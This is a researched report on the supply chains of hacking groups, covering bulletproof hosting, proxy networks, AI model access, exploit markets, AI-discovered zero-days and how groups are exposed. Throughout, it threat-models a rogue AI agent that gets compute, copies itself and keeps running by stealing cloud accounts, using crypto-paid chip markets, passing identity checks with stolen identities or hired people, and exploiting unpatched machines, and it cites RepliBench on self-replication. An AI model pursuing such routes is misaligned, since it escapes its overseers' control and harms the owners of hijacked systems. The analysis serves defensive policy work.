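A hacking group with its own programmers still has to rent servers and register domain names. Many groups also buy proxy connections, which disguise where their traffic comes from, and some now buy access to AI models. Any of these suppliers can turn a customer away. In 2025 and 2026, governments and technology companies repeatedly acted against suppliers that kept serving hackers, but several of those suppliers continued operating, sometimes under a new name within weeks.

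A rogue AI agent might need all of these and would also need enough computing power to run its own model. A hacking group has little use for that much computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to notice.

| Purchase | Who sells it | Usual checks | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Registrars | A working email address or phone number | Registrars, registries, courts |
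| Rented servers | Hosting companies | From identity documents to none at all | The host, the networks that connect it, police |
| Proxy connections | Operators of networks of home devices, and resellers | Often little beyond payment | Companies whose software or services the network uses |
| Payment services | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Proof of identity | Banks, exchanges, sanctions authorities |
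| Access to AI models | AI developers, cloud companies, illicit resellers | An account and a payment method | The developer or cloud company |
| Computing power for AI | Cloud companies, chip sellers, online markets | Identity and fraud checks at large companies, fewer elsewhere | Whoever owns the machines |

### Domain names and payments

Domain names are cheap, and hackers can quickly replace those seized by court order, as COLDRIVER did in 2024.

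Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that hold customers' money have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. American rules require a bank to identify a "person", which in law excludes an AI. But a person or a piece of software can create a cryptocurrency wallet without dealing with a company. The owner usually faces an identity check only when exchanging the cryptocurrency for dollars or euros, and by then the money may have moved far from where it started. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, they laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours.

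A customer who pays a hosting company in cryptocurrency may never need to exchange it for ordinary money. Payment companies can therefore more easily stop hackers from cashing out than from buying servers.

### Bulletproof hosting

Most hosting companies close a customer's account if they learn that the customer is using it to attack people. Some instead attract customers with a reputation for ignoring abuse complaints and police inquiries. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) calls these hosts "bulletproof". Other hosts answer some complaints so that they can plausibly deny helping criminals.

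Stark Industries Solutions is the best-documented case. Two Moldovan brothers set it up in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, as a front for their main company, PQ.Hosting. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* links its servers to state-backed operations from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and to criminal groups. The European Union sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025. Recorded Future's timeline suggests that they were ready:

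- **13 April:** Stark transferred most of the internet addresses it used in Russia to UFO Hosting, a new Russian company.
- **8 May:** Radio Free Europe reported, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers were on the next sanctions list.
- **13 May:** A new registry entry appeared for PQ.Hosting, which took over Stark's network within three days.
- **20 May:** The sanctions took effect.
- **29 May:** PQ.Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and that a new company, THE.Hosting, had all its assets. The legal entity behind THE.Hosting was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.

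The leak gave the brothers 12 days' notice, but the transfers to Russia began almost a month before the leak, so they may already have expected sanctions. Recorded Future judges the sanctions "largely ineffective", partly because the list named Stark but omitted PQ.Hosting. (KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the EU had sanctioned PQ.Hosting, but the entries Recorded Future reproduces cover only Stark and the brothers.) Recorded Future also notes that RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, did not meaningfully intervene as the addresses passed from one company to the next.

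Stark's owners handled the recovery, so the hackers who rented from them had to do very little and could keep the same servers.

Aeza, a Russian host, took longer to react but followed a similar course. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 1 July 2025. On 20 July the security firm Silent Push detected some of Aeza's IP addresses moving to Hypercore. Four months later, in November, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, according to The Record. The Swedish non-profit Qurium told VSquare that hosts like Aeza move their infrastructure to new legal entities within days of American sanctions.

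Aeza also needed other companies to connect it to the rest of the internet. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* found that aurologic, a German company, was still a primary connection for Aeza International, a sanctioned part of the group, after both the American and British sanctions. An aurologic representative said that Aeza Group was not its contractual customer and that the firm complied with German law. He may have been right about the law, because the EU had not sanctioned Aeza.

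Other sanctions in 2025 covered more of the people and companies behind each host. In February, the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* announced sanctions against Zservers, a Russian host that served ransomware gangs, along with six of its members and its British front company, XHOST. In November, sanctions on another Russian host, Media Land, also covered its general director, his financial manager and a man who allegedly collected customers' payments. Naming staff and front companies closes some of the gaps that Stark used. On the day the Media Land sanctions were announced, the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that they would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from attacks. The experience with Stark and Aeza suggests that any effect could be short-lived.

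### The Dutch seizure

Sanctions can still help police later by giving them a charge to bring. KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Dutch financial investigators arrested the co-owners of WorkTitans and MIRhosting, two related hosting companies that had taken over Stark's infrastructure. Investigators suspect them of violating the EU's 2025 sanctions by renting servers to entities that the brothers controlled, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

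No court has convicted either man. MIRhosting's founder says he cut ties with the brothers after the EU listed them. The company also published data from October and November 2025 that it says show attack traffic flowing towards its network and none leaving it.

The Next Web links the seized servers to NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. A Europol operation had already taken down 100 of the group's servers in July 2025, and The Next Web infers from the later seizure that the group rebuilt quickly. It may have, but the 800 seized servers belonged to hosting companies that probably had other customers too, so the number isn't a measure of how much capacity the group had recovered.

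The physical seizure took the machines away, which the sanctions listing alone had not done, but it came a year later. The consultant Cian Heasley told Bloomberg that Russian hackers depend on Western hardware more than they like to admit, and get away with it because police take so long to shut down rogue hosts.

### Proxy networks

A residential proxy network sends a customer's traffic through other people's home devices, such as phones and television boxes, so a defender sees a connection from an ordinary household. The operators recruit devices through preinstalled malware or apps with hidden proxy code. Volt Typhoon built its own network from hijacked routers, but most groups can rent one.

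A few sellers serve many attackers. In one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 of the threat groups it tracks using IPIDEA, a proxy network run by a Chinese company, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Google acted that month to remove IPIDEA's domains, and said this had cut the number of devices available to the operators by "millions" (Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026)). Google's operation drew on research by two security firms, Spur and Lumen, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026).

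Google's next operation, in July, targeted a network called NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, and counted 316 groups using suspected NetNut connections in one week of June. Google worked with the FBI and others to close the accounts NetNut used to control its malware. Android's built-in protection also began disabling apps that contained NetNut's code. Google again estimated that the network lost millions of devices, though it admits that the size of these networks is extremely hard to measure.

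Google also found that when IPIDEA's rivals and partners lose their own devices in a takedown, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Many popular proxy brands were already reselling NetNut under their own names. Customers might notice a drop in quality, but they could keep their accounts with the same seller. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected providers together to have a lasting effect.

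### Access to AI models

An AI developer can close a customer's account in moments, wherever the customer is. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the Chinese spying campaign of 2025. Identifying the right accounts is harder. When Anthropic analyzed attackers who used its models, the most dangerous ones stood out by the techniques they asked about. It expects this difference to fade as more attackers learn to ask for the same things. The software that attackers build around the model to link the stages of an attack will then matter instead, but much of it can run on their own computers, where the developer can't inspect it.

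Attackers can also use another company's models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched.

By late 2026 many attackers had apparently done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that hacking frameworks had become widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model. The NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about people attacking with AI, but a rogue agent could in principle use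 the same open models and resellers.

Open-weight models and resellers both weaken account bans. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, so there is no account to close. A reseller needs accounts with the developer, and some criminals get these by stealing companies' login details. The developer can close such an account, but the reseller may have others, and the developer doesn't know who the real customers are.

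An attacker who switches to an open model after a ban may lose some capability. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. It was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading American models released one to two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. So a ban may set a determined attacker back by some months of AI progress, which helps defenders but does not cut the attacker off completely.

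Banning an AI account could disrupt a rogue agent much more than it disrupts hackers, who can still do the work by hand. An agent whose model runs through the banned account stops unless it has another account, or a copy of its own weights and somewhere to run them.

### Computing power for the model

WannaCry's main program was about 3.6 megabytes and would run on almost any office computer. Qwen3-Coder, a large open-weight model from 2025, takes up about 964 gigabytes at full precision. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model would take 13 H100s. One running copy can serve many agents at once. Compressed or smaller models need far less memory but are usually less capable. A model of this size is also easy to notice on somebody else's network, because its files are huge and it uses the chips heavily.

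The agent could rent chips from a large cloud company, but these companies check customers' identities, limit new accounts and look for signs of fraud. A long-term contract for many chips usually requires a business that can pass credit and export-control checks.

*RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether AI agents could obtain resources, copy themselves and keep running. Many agents could navigate cloud companies' systems, but they struggled with identity checks and other security measures. The models tested are now more than a year and a half old. Newer agents are much more capable, and AI can forge more convincing documents and video. An agent might also use a stolen identity or pay a person to pass the check, as North Korea's remote workers already do with employers.

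The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't show whether suppliers could cut off rogue AI agents, because OpenAI's agents already had computers and didn't need a cloud company to accept them as customers.

Some smaller markets let owners of AI chips rent them out for cryptocurrency, with fewer checks. A few are designed so that software can pay for its own computing power. One supplier advertised hundreds of H100s, and 300 of these chips could hold about two dozen full-size copies of Qwen3-Coder. That could be enough to keep an agent running, but it is a tiny fraction of what the large cloud companies own.

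Stolen accounts are probably the more attractive route for an agent that is good at hacking, because the real customer has already passed the identity check and is paying the bill. Criminals have stolen cloud accounts for years to mine cryptocurrency, and more recently to use AI models at other people's expense. But access can end abruptly. The cloud company or the customer may notice a sudden jump in usage and shut the account down. An agent could spread itself over many accounts, but to maintain that number it would need to steal new ones at least as fast as defenders closed the old ones.

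Hijacking large numbers of home computers would avoid cloud companies, but running a large model across slow, mismatched machines is difficult, and the research on it is mostly theoretical. Buying chips would give an agent the most control, but the agent would need a lot of money and people to install and maintain the hardware. Any of those people could steal the chips or call the police.

### Would cutting off supplies stop an agent?

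The history of hosting and proxies mostly supports the view that a rogue agent will always find an intermediary or a careless seller of computing power. Stark changed its name, Aeza found a front company and kept its German connection, and proxy operators bought from one another. Some people nevertheless see computing power as the best place to stop a rogue agent, because it is expensive, visible and largely in the hands of a few companies.

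But these businesses recovered cheaply, because moving internet addresses to a new company is mainly paperwork and Stark's machines stayed where they were. If police seized the chips of a company selling AI computing power, the company would have to replace hardware worth far more than the same number of ordinary servers. Sellers of AI computing power would therefore probably be easier to shut down than the record of bulletproof hosting suggests, if police were willing to take the machines.

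There is less reason for reassurance about stolen accounts, because using them doesn't require a careless or dishonest seller. Stopping their use depends on how quickly cloud companies and their customers notice the theft. Unlike the investigators who pursued Stark, they can close an account without a court order or another country's help.

Suppliers are more likely to keep a rogue agent small than to eliminate it. An agent that needs only a dozen chips has to find just one lax seller or one neglected account, but running thousands of copies takes far more chips, and few owners have enough to lose track of that many.

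A lax seller could make an agent more resilient than its own abilities would suggest. Stark's owners kept their customers online through the sanctions, and would have done the same for an AI customer. But unlike the agent, such a seller has property and can go to prison. If the seller knew it was hosting a rogue agent, the threat of arrest might persuade it to stop.

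## Where do exploits come from, and what do they cost?

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Hacking groups can write exploits, buy them or steal them. They can also wait for a software maker to publish a patch, work out what it fixes, and attack machines that haven't installed it. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, and brokers advertise payouts of millions of dollars for the best ones. In 2026 AI models began finding and exploiting zero-days for thousands of dollars, which helps an adversary with little money. But most intrusions don't use a zero-day, so this matters less than you'd expect from the prices.

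### How common are zero-days?

Intruders often log in with stolen details rather than use an exploit. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that 22% began this way and 20% began with a software flaw. The 20% includes n-days, which are publicly known flaws that have a patch but remain on machines nobody has updated.

Google's counts of exploited flaws may overstate the role of zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google saw attackers exploit only 127 of the flaws disclosed in 2025, so most of those exploited flaws were zero-days. But the counts give a flaw that one group used against a single embassy the same weight as one that many gangs used against thousands of companies. They also leave out older flaws, such as the one from 2012 that APT12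 was still exploiting in 2014.

N-days account for most of the recent growth in exploited flaws. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. The total for both kinds rose from 10.5 to 18 a month (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*), so n-days made up about 60% of the increase. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to turn patches into exploits with AI than to search for new flaws.

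### How do groups obtain exploits?

Google identified who had used 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). It linked 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments. Charrier and colleagues attribute at least 10 to Chinese spying groups and 9 to criminals. For the first time, Google linked more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state-backed spying groups. A government without skilled researchers can now buy spyware that already includes the exploits.

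State-backed groups used to guard their zero-days closely, but Chinese groups now seem to share them. Charrier and colleagues infer this from how soon several otherwise separate groups start exploiting the same flaw. They also describe Chinese hackers who broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products.

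Chinese law gives the state another source. Since September 2021, regulations have required companies that make network products to report any flaw they learn of to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the Ministry of State Security has access to these reports. Its hackers may therefore learn about a flaw before a patch exists.

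Criminals can obtain zero-days too. In July 2025, a group that overlaps with Evil Corp used one to break into a victim's network. Google had not seen the group do this before. At least one other group exploited the same flaw during that period, so both may have bought it from the same seller.

Once an exploit leaks, its original owner can't control who uses it. The WannaCry worm spread with an exploit that somebody had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that many machines were still unpatched when the worm struck, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch.

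Some groups also use AI to work through publicly known flaws. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse these flaws and check that exploits worked. A team without AI would struggle to do this on the same scale.

### How long does a zero-day stay secret?

The best-known evidence on how long zero-days last is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which covers more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and developers needed a median of 22 days to turn one into a working exploit (Federal Times, 2017). In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stockpile.

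A government that held a good exploit could therefore expect to use it for years. The study also found that labour accounts for little of an exploit's price. Buyers pay mainly for usefulness and scarcity, so an exploit that takes only three weeks to write can still be expensive.

Individual flaws varied widely around the average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* notes that the study doesn't identify who supplied the data, and one supplier's collection may not be typical. The 5.7% is also a minimum, because the figures leave out rivals who find a flaw and keep it secret. All the data predate AI models that can search for flaws.

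### What do brokers offer?

Exploit brokers buy from researchers and sell mainly to governments. Their published price lists give the maximum they say they will pay, usually for an attack that works reliably on an up-to-date device. In 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for attacks on iPhones and Android phones. It still offers millions, according to *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker*, and claims to resell only to the Russian government and local companies.

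A broker may advertise a huge sum to attract attention and rarely or never pay it. But private prices can exceed published ones. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that its prices were three to five times those listed by Zerodium, then a prominent American broker.

Researchers who report a flaw to its maker usually earn far less than those who sell to brokers. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* describes a man who received $1,000 for a flaw he reported in August 2026, which attackers also exploited. This payment is not directly comparable to Crowdfense's $3 million, because a broker's top price would normally require an exploit that escapes the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. The flaw alone did not allow that.

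### What did a broker pay Peter Williams?

Actual payments rarely become public, but a U.S. criminal case revealed some. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's military and a spy agency, was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he stole at least eight exploit components over three years that the company meant to sell only to the American government and selected allies. He sold them to Operation Zero.

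The Hacker News (2026) reports that the sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) says Williams received $1.3 million. Part of the money was for support after the sale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, so the buyer paid for more than code.

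Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to give up $1.3 million, including a house, watches and jewellery. The United States also sanctioned Operation Zero and Sergey Zelenyuk, whom investigators had identified as the buyer.

The payments work out at $162,500 per component, or $500,000 if Williams had received the full $4 million. L3Harris's estimated loss of $35 million is almost $4.4 million per component. Some of this gap may reflect lost business rather than the value of the code. Williams also had a weak bargaining position because he could offer stolen American tools to few buyers. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that, according to his lawyer, Williams chose the products he believed "least likely to create harm". If so, these may have been among the less valuable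 ones.

### What have AI models found?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of the model's hacking ability, gave access only to selected companies and software developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found almost all of them without human help after a first instruction. Some were decades old, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Experts checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

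The bigger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times, though in a test version of the browser without some of its defences. Staff with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. After several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos had no exploit that worked from another machine, although it wrote several that gave full control to someone who already had an account.

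Mythos also wrote working exploits for n-days, including 8 of 18 Firefox patches in about 12 hours and 8 exploits from 21 Windows patches for $15,700. The Windows exploits again require some access to the machine, so an intruder would need another way in. Xiao and colleagues add that a real campaign involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google had found attackers using an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input.

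Ordinary commercial models are improving quickly too. The security company Xint tested seven of them on a critical zero-day in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model of eight months earlier spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and by September the cost had fallen to $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in these results. It also knew that the code contained a critical flaw, whereas an attacker would have to pay for many searches that found nothing.

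| Test | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos on OpenBSD, 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A flaw that can crash machines, and several dozen other findings |
| Mythos on FFmpeg, video software, several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important flaws, one of them 16 years old |
| Mythos on known Linux flaws | Under $2,000 | One exploit that gives a user full control |
| Mythos on 21 Windows patches | $15,700 | Eight exploits that give a user full control |
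| Commercial model on V8, September 2026 | $4.24 | One critical flaw, but no exploit reported |

In May 2026 Google announced that a criminal group with a record of large attacks had a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. It was the first such case Google had found, and the group had planned to use the exploit widely. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, an extra login check, in a popular system administration tool. Google inferred that AI had written it partly because the code included an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. Google worked with the tool's maker on a patch and says it may have prevented the attack.

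The Next Web credits Google's AI agent Big Sleep with finding the flaw first, but Google's announcement lists Big Sleep only as one of its general defences. The case shows that a criminal group could use AI to obtain a zero-day without Mythos, which wasn't on general sale. We can't tell from one exploit how many others Google missed, or how much human help the AI needed.

### A worked comparison

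Published figures allow a rough comparison between the cost of buying an exploit and the cost of finding one with AI. The broker paid Williams an average of $162,500 for each component. Adding the $20,000 cost of finding a flaw in the OpenBSD search to the $2,000 cost of the Linux exploit gives an estimate of $22,000 for finding a flaw with AI and making it usable, about a seventh of what the broker paid.

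This comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Each of Williams's components was worth the same and was equivalent to one complete exploit.
- A $20,000 search finds at least one flaw that can give an attacker control. The main OpenBSD flaw could only crash machines.
- An exploit for a new flaw costs as much to write as one for the known Linux flaws.
- The searcher pays only for running the model, with nothing for staff or test equipment.

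The second assumption matters most. If only one search in eight found a usable flaw, the cost would rise to $162,000, almost exactly what Operation Zero paid. The $50 that Anthropic spent on the run that found the OpenBSD flaw would be a misleading estimate, because nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed.

The two products also differ in that a broker's customer gets a tool that somebody has already tested, perhaps with support and a promise that no one else has it. The comparison doesn't cover the iPhone exploits for which Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million, because Anthropic hasn't published the cost of finding a comparable one.

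At $22,000, an exploit would still cost more than the $10,000 budget of a single skilled hacker in RAND's levels of operational capacity, but much less than the $1 million budget of a team of ten. That team could already have afforded Williams's price, so the saving matters most to small groups and to an AI agent that has computing power but no money to pay a broker. An agent running its own model would need chip time instead of money to search for exploits, and it wouldn't have to persuade a seller to trust it.

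### Do faster patches cancel the advantage?

Defenders can run the same searches. Anthropic gave Mythos to major software developers first so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can check code before releasing it. They compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that find flaws by feeding a program random data. Security specialists once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence.

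The transition is likely to be harder, because finding a flaw is only the first step towards removing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The number of flaws disclosed each month has since risen to 10,740 in August 2026, about twice as many as in January. Software makers have to check and fix all of these, and their customers then have to install the patches.

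A patch can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. For example, Hacktron, an AI research agent working for defenders, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, software that lets staff control computers remotely. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February 2026, and five more groups joined in within a week, according to Markovic. The disclosure gave them a way into organisations that were slow to install the patch.

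Zafran, a security company, cites Mandiant's finding that the time between patch and attack fell from 63 days to less than zero over seven years, so exploitation now typically starts before a patch is available. Much of that decline came before AI could write good exploits. AI now threatens the week or two that many organisations still assume they have to install a patch. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos would have finished all eight Windows exploits before then.

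Software makers can shorten this delay. Mozilla now releases Firefox's smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. But quicker releases don't help machines that never receive them, such as the old routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked. Industrial controllers and medical devices are also hard to update, because their owners can't easily switch them off.

Neglected machines matter more to an adversary that can use any machine than to one with a specific target. A spy agency that needs one ministry's files has to break into that ministry, and may need a zero-day if the network is well maintained. A rogue agent that only needs somewhere to run can choose among all the machines connected to the internet, so a cheap n-day exploit might be enough. Better patching would then protect the organisations that patch, but the agent could still run on other machines.

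An agent that needs AI chips has fewer machines to choose from, but the software on those machines has flaws too. Google counted more than 1,500 newly disclosed flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026. Of these, 212 were in programs that run AI models, and nearly a quarter of the 212 came from weaknesses that can let an attacker, for example, use up the owner's computing power. Owners of AI chips therefore have a particular reason to install patches quickly.

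Faster discovery could also hurt the states that now have the advantage. A stockpile is valuable because its flaws stay secret, and defenders' AI models are finding flaws that people had missed for decades. If RAND's average of 6.9 years falls to a few months, a government would have to keep replacing exploits it had expected to use for years. An adversary that finds flaws only when it needs them would lose much less, though it would also have less time to use each one.

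## What mistakes and betrayals have exposed hacking groups?

Hacking groups try to hide who their members are, where they work and which networks they have entered. These secrets have come out in four main ways: members' personal habits linked them to their employer, groups reused tools and servers, rival intelligence services broke into their networks, and insiders or enemies published their files. An AI agent has no private life to expose it, but it could be exposed in the other three ways. AI agents also tend to write down what they are doing and why, and defenders have already found some of these notes.

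### Personal habits

The four Russian officers whom the Dutch caught on 13 April 2018 belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They had parked a car full of electronic equipment beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation was trying to identify the substance that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. Dutch military intelligence had been watching the officers and stopped them with British help. The officers took some precautions but were less careful about other things. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reports that they had taken the rubbish from their hotel room with them and tried to destroy their phones.

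| Evidence | What investigators learned |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic passports | The serial numbers were almost identical |
| A taxi receipt | One journey began at GRU headquarters and ended at a Moscow airport |
| A mobile phone | Somebody had activated it near the Russian services' centre in Moscow |
| A laptop | It had links to operations in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia |
| A Russian car register | One officer had registered his Lada at his unit's address |

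The most damaging mistake was registering a car at the address of Unit 26165, which runs APT28. Bellingcat's *305 Car Registrations May Point to Massive GRU Security Breach* (2018) describes how investigators searched the register for other vehicles at that address and found 305 suspected colleagues of the car's owner. The records gave their full names, passport numbers and, in most cases, mobile numbers. Bellingcat did not establish that all 305 worked there.

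Two years later the same method worked on Unit 74455, the GRU unit behind the group Sandworm. Bellingcat's *Russian Vehicle Registration Leak Reveals Additional GRU Hackers* (2020) matched entries in another leaked register to three men the FBI wanted. The GRU may not have ignored the first scandal, since the registrations may have predated it and nobody can withdraw copies of a leaked database.

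Some of these records predate a hacker's career. DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline* describes files from a Moscow technical university that link graduates to both GRU units. Other records come from everyday activities such as ordering food. In *Food Delivery Leak Unmasks Russian Security Agents* (2022), Bellingcat searched a delivery service's leaked customer data for orders to GRU headquarters. It also identified a contact of the team that poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, partly because he had registered with his work email address.

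Exposure did not necessarily end the careers of the four officers caught in The Hague. The Dutch published their names that October, and American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers the same day. One of the four, Evgenii Serebriakov, has commanded Sandworm since spring 2022, according to a *Wired* report that Synack's *Sandworm’s kingpin, a CISA ransomware pilot and pandemic scams* summarises.

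### Reused tools and servers

Reusing equipment saves a group time and money, but it lets investigators connect one operation to another. For example, the laptop from The Hague linked its owners to operations in three other countries.

Chinese contractors made a similar mistake with domain names. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that has published the names of Chinese hackers since 2017, began with APT3. It found that two men who had registered domains used by APT3's malware were shareholders in Boyusec. Both were among the three Boyusec employees charged six months later. Intrusion Truth has also used personal records, including Uber receipts that placed a man it linked to APT10 at a Ministry of State Security office in Tianjin. Nobody has publicly established who runs Intrusion Truth or how it got those receipts, so a rival government may have helped.

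Journalists at The Insider exposed the hackers of Unit 29155, the part of the GRU better known for the Skripal poisoning, after accessing an unsecured server. Militarnyi's *GRU Hacker Unit Exposed After Journalists Access Unsecured Server* reports their conclusion that most of the team's operations failed because of low morale and corrupt leadership. Two of the men in charge of setting up the team had no technical expertise, which may help explain why the server was unsecured.

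### The camera outside APT29's office

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, broke into the network of a university building near Red Square in Moscow. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that they had found the workplace of APT29, where about ten people were usually active. The Dutch could follow the group's work on the network. They also got into a security camera in the corridor, photographed everyone who came in, and compared the photos with pictures of known Russian spies. From this comparison they concluded that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service led the group.

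That November APT29 entered the unclassified part of the US State Department's network. For 24 hours the group kept trying to reach its malware through command-and-control servers, but the Americans quickly cut off each attempt because the Dutch had told them where the servers were. The deputy director of the US National Security Agency later said his staff could watch the attackers change their methods. APT29's habit of keeping replacements ready was much less useful while its opponents could see them.

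Even so, before the Americans removed the group from the State Department's network, it used its access there to send a White House employee a deceptive email. He entered his password on a fake page, and the group then read some of President Obama's emails.

The Dutch lost their access after one to two and a half years. APT29 may never have discovered them, since a routine change such as a new firewall can shut an intruder out. The account comes from six anonymous American and Dutch sources, and the AIVD declined to comment. The Independent offers some support, reporting that American officials had earlier described an unnamed ally hacking the Russians' computers and cameras. The officials' disclosures angered the Dutch services, which became more cautious about sharing intelligence.

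### Leaks by insiders and enemies

In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *APT Down*, an analysis of files copied around 10 June from an active state hacker's work machine and a server he rented. Saber and cyb0rg (2025) call him "Kim" and believe that he belonged to Kimsuky, a North Korean group. The files included about 20,000 entries of browser history, many passwords and a manual for one of his backdoors. Kim had reused patterns in his passwords. Every copy of his tool for imitating login pages had the same weakness, so anyone who understood one copy could find others.

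The files also contained evidence of current operations. Logs recorded a three-day-old attack on South Korea's military counterintelligence agency, and other files suggested access to Onnara, the platform South Korean civil servants use to handle documents. *Phrack*'s staff warned the counterintelligence agency on 16 June and several other bodies in mid-July. In October, an interior ministry official confirmed signs of access to Onnara, according to Asia Business Daily. He said the ministry had identified them around mid-July through the National Intelligence Service. Given the dates, the warnings may have prompted the discovery.

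The intrusion had apparently lasted about three years. Daum's *E-government holes* reports that about 650 of officials' login certificates had leaked. The government tightened its remote access and planned to replace the certificates with biometric checks, according to New Kerala's *South Korea Security Crisis*.

The files from Kim's own computer were much more useful for finding victims than for attribution, and researchers could not agree on which country he worked for. He translated error messages into Chinese, and The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government, But Was It Really North Korea* (2025) describes an intense debate over who was responsible. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* links the operation both to North Korea and to Chinese resources.

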